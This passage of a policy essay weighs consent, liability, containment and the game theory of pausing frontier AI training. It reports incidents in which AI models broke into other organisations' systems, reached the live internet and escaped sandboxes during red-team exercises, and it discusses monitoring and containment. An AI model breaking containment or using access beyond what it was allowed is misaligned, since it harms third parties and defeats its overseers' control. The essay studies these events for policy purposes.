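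The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson avoids this result by allowing other considerations to outweigh the right not to be put at risk. On his account, imposing a risk on someone is acceptable only as part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Roads may pass this test because pedestrians need ambulances and deliveries, and many of them also drive.

People can also consent through democratic institutions. Legislators whom voters can remove decide how much risk the public should bear, and officials apply the limit, as the FAA does for rocket launches. People who live near a launch site don't have to consent individually. But this counts as consent only if someone accountable to the public makes the decision before the risk begins. No US law sets an acceptable level of public risk for a training run, so employees like those on call in June decide instead.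 Congress also couldn't consent on behalf of the users of an Australian portal or a German wiki.

Defenders of AI development can reply that societies permit many risks without asking each person, and that the public gains from this. A better model might help researchers find a drug that saves people who have never used AI. This is a strong reply to anyone who demands consent from every individual, but a weaker defence of current practice, because societies usually attach conditions to the risks they permit. Drivers need a licence and insurance, and they face much the same danger from one another. AI training comes with few such conditions, and the risk mostly runs one way, since the teacher with the chemistry wiki doesn't send agents into OpenAI's computers.

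The gains also don't necessarily go to the people who suffer the losses. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face was an internal prototype that OpenAI has since deactivated. Research on it may improve later products, but the victims will never be able to use the model itself.

### What Americans tell pollsters

Polls give some idea of what the American public would accept. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if those rules slow development. He also says 67% think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. Wiblin, who favours slowing AI down, doesn't name the pollsters or give the wording of the questions. The first figure may come from a 2025 Gallup survey, in which 80% of US adults gave the same answer. If so, it predates the breaches.

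In an exit poll at the November 2026 congressional elections, AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor for 56% of voters, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. Much of this may reflect worries about electricity and water rather than dangerous models, and the exit poll doesn't separate the two. Wiblin thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important cause of the backlash against the governing party.

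These results make it hard to argue that Americans have tacitly agreed to AI development at its present pace. They don't show that Americans would refuse a particular training run, because respondents weren't asked about any level of risk or a power to halt training. Someone who wants safety rules may be satisfied with rules that let most runs continue.

### Substitutes for consent

US rules allow trials of some emergency treatments on patients who can't consent because they are unconscious, for instance after a cardiac arrest. Investigators must first consult representatives of the communities where the trial will take place and publish its plans and risks. An independent committee then monitors the data. Regulators could ask the same of AI developers before a large training run. But the emergency rules also require a prospect of direct benefit to the patients, and a developer can't promise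 that to every stranger who might be harmed.

Public representatives can reasonably accept a limited risk on behalf of the people they represent. It is much harder to see how they could accept a risk of human extinction, since that risk would also fall on people in other countries, and extinction would prevent later generations from existing. Representatives would also depend on developers for most of their information, unless outside evaluators could report to them directly.

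Liability would give developers a financial reason to prevent harm. Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, says the law is unclear about whether an agent counts as an extension of the company that runs it. According to another Fortune (2026) report, responsibility will probably fall on the company that made the agent. Two of the bills that Crowell & Moring describe would let people sue over hacking by AI agents. But victims can't sue over a break-in they don't know about, so liability would also require a duty to notify them.

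A company also can't pay more than it is worth. If a developer worth $1 trillion starts a run with a one in 1,000 chance of causing $50 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $50 billion, but the expected payment is at most $1 billion. Liability alone therefore gives the developer far too little reason to be careful. Drug trials have the same problem on a smaller scale. TeGenero filed for insolvency within four months of the TGN1412 trial.

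Compensation works best for losses that money can repair. OpenAI could pay for the machines Hugging Face rebuilt and the hours its staff worked. According to TechSpot, OpenAI already spends more than $500,000 a day reviewing its agents' activity as part of the investigation, but that money doesn't go to the victims. US drug-trial rules set a low standard for compensation. In trials with more than minimal risk, investigators must tell participants whether compensation is available, but they don't have to provide any.

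Nuclear power offers a better model for compensating victims. US operators must carry insurance and contribute to a shared pool if a serious accident happens at any US plant. Together these provide about $16 billion, and Congress has to decide how to handle damage beyond that. A similar pool for AI could pay victims quickly after a breach, but no pool could compensate for a catastrophe that killed most people.

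Containment is the substitute for consent that most resembles the rule for flight-test areas. If it works, strangers are not exposed to the risk, so a developer doesn't need their consent. NDTV reports that OpenAI has barred internet access during frontier training and resumed reinforcement learning on its most advanced models on 1 October. Even so, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system.

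A pilot can see that the aircraft is over water, but Anthropic and its testing partner thought Claude's test environment was sealed and learned that it wasn't months after the first incident. A containment rule should therefore require someone to check the seal before each run and monitor it throughout, and the run should stop if the monitoring fails, as a test flight would. This could limit the losses from models that can't defeat the safeguards, though Yudkowsky and Soares would deny that it could limit the losses from a superintelligence.

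Containment can also make tests less informative. Anthropic acknowledges that internet access makes a test more realistic, and a model may more easily recognise a sealed environment as a test. Flight testers face a milder version of this problem, since they learn little about flying in heavy traffic over an empty desert. They start there anyway, and move to busier airspace only after they have shown that the aircraft can fly safely.

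## Whether a halt works when competitors continue

Even if a company contains its training run perfectly, it protects people only from its own accidents. If a rival takes the same dangerous step a month later, the rival's accident can hurt the people the first company protected by halting.

Drug companies that continue their own trials seldom undermine a halt to a competitor's trial. The FDA regulates every sponsor that wants to test a drug on Americans, and each trial mostly endangers its own volunteers.

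### Races in medicine and aviation

Drug companies, however, also race, and their rivals continue when one of them is halted. In September 2020 AstraZeneca paused its Covid-19 vaccine trials worldwide after a British volunteer developed a serious neurological illness. The British trial resumed within a week, but the FDA kept the American one on hold until 23 October. Pfizer and Moderna carried on and had US authorisation by the end of the year. AstraZeneca never got it, partly for other reasons. The hold may have hurt the company badly, but it kept American volunteers from receiving a suspect vaccine regardless of what Pfizer did.

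Companies in a drug race don't all face the same regulator. Russia registered its Sputnik V vaccine in August 2020, after trials in only 76 people. But the extra risk fell on the people who took Sputnik V, not on AstraZeneca's volunteers.

Competition may also shorten a hold. In July 2016 the FDA stopped Juno Therapeutics' trial of a leukaemia treatment after patients died of brain swelling. Juno was racing Novartis and Kite Pharma to sell the first treatment of its type. Juno blamed a chemotherapy drug given beforehand, proposed to drop that drug, and had permission to restart within a week. Two more patients died of brain swelling that November, and Juno later abandoned the treatment. Nobody has shown that the race caused the early restart, but a company in Juno's position has a strong reason to accept the first plausible explanation.

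During the Cold War, no regulator could stop both American and Soviet aircraft programmes. The US Air Force grounded its new F-100 fighters from November 1954 to February 1955 after a series of crashes, and engineers enlarged the tail. The Soviet Union continued work on the MiG-19, which entered service in March. The grounding still protected American pilots from a faulty aircraft, while a Soviet fighter could threaten them only in a war.

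The race to build a supersonic airliner is a closer parallel to AI development. The Soviet Tu-144 first flew two months before the Anglo-French Concorde. In 1973 a Tu-144 crashed at the Paris Air Show, killing its crew of six and eight people on the ground. A halt to Concorde's test flights would not have saved the people on the ground. The damage was limited to one aircraft and one village, but an AI accident might spread much further.

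### A game between two laboratories

This example uses invented numbers to show when a rival makes a halt pointless. Two laboratories, A and B, each choose whether to pause or continue. Each would lose 100 in a disaster. The chance of a disaster is 10% if both continue, 8% if only one does, and zero if neither does. A laboratory that continues alone gains W, the value of getting ahead, and the other loses W.

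| A's choice | B's choice | A's average result at W = 5 | A's average result at W = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Pause | 0 | 0 |
| Continue | Pause | 5 − 8 = −3 | 9 − 8 = 1 |
| Pause | Continue | −5 − 8 = −13 | −9 − 8 = −17 |
| Continue | Continue | −10 | −10 |

At W = 5, A does best to copy B. If B pauses, A gets 0 by pausing and −3 by continuing. If B continues, A gets −10 by continuing and −13 by pausing. This is an assurance game. Both laboratories would like a joint pause, but each will continue if it expects the other to, so trustworthy verification may be enough to get both to pause.

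Verification doesn't have to be perfect. If A believes that B will pause with probability q, pausing gives A an average of −13(1 − q) and continuing gives it −3q − 10(1 − q), so pausing is better if q is above 50%. At W = 7, A would need to be more than 83% sure that B will pause.

At W = 9, A continues whatever B does, because continuing gives it 1 rather than 0 if B pauses, and −10 rather than −17 if B continues. B reasons in the same way, so both end up with −10, although both could have had 0 by pausing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and verification can't solve it, since A would continue even if it knew that B had paused. Enforcement can solve it, because a penalty of more than 1 for continuing turns the game back into an assurance game, and a penalty of more than 7 makes pausing the better choice whatever the other laboratory does.

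With these chances of disaster, a laboratory would pause when W is below 2 even if its rival continued, because pausing alone reduces its expected loss from a disaster by 2. When W is above 8, neither laboratory would pause without a penalty.

The laboratories may also disagree about the danger. Suppose W is 5, but B thinks each chance of disaster is a tenth of the figure above. B then values continuing alone at 5 − 0.8 = 4.2, so it will continue even if A pauses, and if A knows this, A will continue too. A single sceptic with a competitive model can therefore prevent a joint pause that everyone else wants.

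### What a lead can pay for

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a more gradual choice. Several teams race to build the first transformative AI, and each chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Winning safely is worth 1 to a team, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's safe victory is worth 1 − e, where e, or enmity, measures how much the teams would hate to lose to one another.

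Take two teams that know each other's capability, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. That gives the follower about s − Δ, and accepting defeat gives it s(1 − e). It prefers defeat as long as

s ≤ Δ / e.

The leader can therefore set its safety level as high as Δ / e. With a lead of 0.2 and the highest enmity, e = 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.2, and a disaster follows 80% of the time. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can double its safety level to 0.4, and the chance of disaster drops to 60%. In both cases, a longer lead would allow more safety.

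Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that more teams and more enmity can increase the danger, and that knowing more about capabilities increases it too. A team that learns it is slightly behind has a reason to take risks to catch up, and the leader has a reason to respond. This is compatible with the assurance game, where the laboratories verify each other's conduct, because an inspector could confirm that a company has stopped training without telling rivals how good its models are. By this reasoning, regularly publishing each company's perplexity, as OpenAI has promised to do for its own models, has a risk as well as a benefit.

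### Promises that depend on rivals

Companies have already changed their safety policies in response to competitors. Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that unconditional promise in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

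OpenAI had reserved a similar exception. According to *openai says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), the company wrote that it might change its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risk had changed and to acknowledge the change publicly, while keeping its own safeguards at a more protective level. OpenAI has since begun rewriting the policy that contained this exception.

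The exceptions make sense in the game because, when W is above 2, a laboratory does worse by pausing than by continuing if its rival continues, and its pause lowers the chance of disaster only from 10% to 8%. Anthropic's condition also fits *Racing to the Precipice*, since a company with a long lead can be careful without losing the race.

But with an unconditional promise, rivals could expect at least one company to pause. If two companies instead each promise to pause only when the other does, both can keep their promises without ever pausing. Defenders of the old promise could add that companies are rarely far ahead of one another, so a condition about a significant lead may seldom apply. However, an unconditional promise that a company will break under pressure gives rivals no assurance, and Anthropic dropped this one before any rival could rely on it in an emergency.

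### The pauses of 2026

Even without an unconditional promise, both companies paused some of their work later that year. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (RL) on the latest models the company intended to release. OpenAI paused because of the break-in at Hugging Face and early signs that Astra might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. Staff used the time to attack their own research environments in search of weaknesses and to extend monitoring. The largest planned RL run stayed on hold longer, until 28 August, according to OpenAI's later post *Path to Astra*.

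OpenAI says the new security standards were very costly and delayed its research. Some of the cost continues after a pause ends. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computation used to run the models it monitors. A rival that doesn't monitor its models can use that computation to make them more capable.

Anthropic slowed some of its work at about the same time. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, dated 31 August, it said it had stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. Both companies acted after their models had broken into other organisations' systems, so the timing doesn't show that either was responding to the other. Not everyone slowed down; Elon Musk's AI company released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, according to 9to5Mac's *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6* (2026).

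OpenAI's next pause began in September, after a model in training reached the live internet. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, but IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, which draws on OpenAI's own report, dates it to 20 September. The later date fits OpenAI's statement, reported by ANI, that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. The earlier date is probably a misprint with a missing zero.

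The September pause was broader than the one in August. IANS quotes OpenAI as saying its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. OpenAI stopped the affected run, then decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and done more security testing. The wider pause began after the first stop, so it lasted at most 11 days. OpenAI also decided never to resume training the model involved.

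During those 11 days, OpenAI told teams of AI agents to try to escape. According to ANI, the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and errors in the company's own services, which let them leave their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws before it resumed. A short pause can therefore help if staff already know what kind of weakness they are looking for, but it is much less likely to be enough to discover why a model tries to escape.

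Rivals kept launching models after OpenAI paused. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September (Reuters, *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026), and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September (9to5Google, *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*, 2026). Both companies had trained these models earlier, so the launches show only that they kept selling and are weak evidence of how fast they were training. OpenAI later said that the pause had hurt its competitive position, but it gave no figure that outsiders could check (第一财经, a Chinese business outlet, *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发*, 2026).

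Outsiders would also have struggled to verify the pause. OpenAI resumed on 1 October but announced this only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A rival that had agreed to pause for as long as OpenAI did could have waited three weeks too long. If companies expect such a delay, they will be slower to agree to a joint pause.

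Only one of these delays concerned pretraining. Anthropic moved its next pretraining run from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and Amodei says that no incident prompted it. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller experiments continue, which will make up for some, but far from all, of the lost time. Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 other employees. These transfers may slow the company for longer than the delay does.

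Anthropic's share price rose 16% on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, a fuller Chinese version of the article. A broker recommended the shares and they joined a major index the same day, so the rise doesn't prove that investors liked the delay, but six weeks evidently didn't frighten them. The article also cites Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, who argues that slowing down suits AI companies because each improvement costs far more than the last. If he is right, W may be smaller than the companies' talk of a race suggests.

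### How long one developer could wait

The effect of a lone halt depends on who halts. If the leader stops, no other company reaches the forbidden step until it catches up. Until then, the halt protects people almost as well as a joint one would. If a company in third place stops, the leader takes the step anyway.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Amodei has an interest in showing that his six-week pause is a sacrifice, but independent figures are similar. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the US frontier by seven months on average since 2023. In October 2025, it had estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download, lagged by about three months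 on average.

Those averages predate the models of mid-2026. In September, Xiaomi said that its open model MiMo-V2.6-Pro had scored about 46 on the Artificial Analysis index of model intelligence, the highest for any open model. Claude Opus 5.5, the leader overall, scored 58. Open models were still behind, but a gap in index scores doesn't convert directly into months.

If the leader is L months ahead and stops all progress, its lead lasts L months. If it continues at a fraction k of its usual speed, the lead lasts

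L / (1 − k).

A developer with a three-month lead over an American rival would keep it for three months if it halted, or six months if it continued at half speed. A seven-month lead over Chinese developers would last seven months under a halt, or 14 months at half speed. A six-week halt would use up nearly half of the first lead and a fifth of the second.

Followers may slow down when the leader halts, because some of their progress comes from copying its published methods and training on its models' answers, and a halt leaves them with nothing new to copy. But a follower that steals the leader's weights catches up at once, so a company that stops at a dangerous checkpoint has to guard its weights for as long as the halt lasts.

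The leading company could probably stop alone for a few months before an American rival caught up. That is long enough for repairs like the ones OpenAI made in September and for a serious study of one model, but it would give researchers very little time to develop a theory of which warning signs matter. A longer halt would need other American companies to join, and a halt of more than about a year would need China to join too.

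### Pausing together

In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. A company whose model failed would pause certain work and tell the other developers, who would pause related work as well. The developers would then study the danger, agree on precautions, and resume only when they had met set safety thresholds.

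If a company that reports a bad result has to stop alone, its rivals gain a lead. If everyone has to stop, the company loses much less by reporting. But a rival whose models have passed every test will resent waiting, and may argue that its work isn't related to the problem. A company might also run less demanding tests to avoid stopping the whole industry.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement with one another, hire a single auditor to test all their models, or pause because a law requires it. Voluntary pauses do little for companies that don't trust each other. A shared auditor could provide the verification that suffices at W = 5, but only the law can impose the penalty needed at W = 9.

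An agreement may also be illegal. Competition law generally forbids companies to agree to limit what they produce, and a joint slowdown could look like a cartel. UA.News reports that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be lawful. After OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Zvi Mowshowitz suggested in thezvi that Anthropic, which was ahead, could refrain from releasing another top model until the end of the year unless OpenAI released an upgrade or someone else caught up. Anthropic would not announce this, to avoid legal trouble. But OpenAI would then have to guess what Anthropic was doing, and cooperation in the assurance game depends on each side being fairly sure that the other will cooperate.

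Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, proposed three steps: embedded evaluators, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to the first. It makes sense to start with evaluators because they could provide the evidence that coordination requires. But none of the evaluators now at OpenAI has the job of telling Anthropic whether OpenAI has stopped training.

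By his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei had concluded that voluntary measures were not enough, and he wants a law covering companies at or near the frontier. According to UA.News, he considers controlling the pace either by limiting the computation that companies use to develop capabilities or by forbidding them to train and deploy models above a set level of ability without suitable safeguards. He prefers the second. Either rule would bind an American company too sceptical to join a voluntary agreement, and the second would let a company with suitable safeguards continue.

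Critics suspect that Anthropic wants rules that would keep competitors out. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused the company in 2025 of using fear to capture its regulators. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that such capture normally happens slowly and in private, but the public is watching the AI debate closely. His reply weakens the accusation but doesn't settle where the threshold should lie, which Amodei leaves to the regulator. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, denies that the industry needs to slow down, though his company would lose chip orders if it did.

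OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American brokers, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). The companies hope to set it up by early 2027.

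Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed a body of this kind in July. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes a board made up mostly of independent experts and funded by the AI companies. At first, developers would voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release. Later, a model would have to pass the tests before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

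FINRA has power because US law requires almost every firm that sells securities to the public to join it, and it can fine or expel its members. A voluntary body would have no such power over a company that didn't join. The July proposal also covers only release, so a company could keep training while its rivals' finished models waited for approval. The proposal would still remove part of the reward for racing, because a company that trained a model first couldn't sell it in the United States until it passed. But the company could still gain an advantage by using the model internally to build the next one.

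Hassabis would apply the rules to models from every country but doesn't explain how an American body would make Chinese developers comply. The body could keep their products off the US market but couldn't stop them training at home, and a ban would do little to stop people downloading open models. Some Chinese developers also disagree with the aim. TechCentral reports that Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu AI, thinks security comes from broad access to the technology.

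Only governments could arrange a halt that included China. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two governments could use the incident channel to send the kind of warning that coordinated pausing relies on, but neither has promised to stop anything when it receives one. On 26 September, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

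Verification between the two countries would also be harder than between two companies in California. Satellites can show a large data centre and roughly how much power it uses, but not whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. An agreement to halt would probably need inspectors inside the data centres, or equipment on the chips that both governments trusted.
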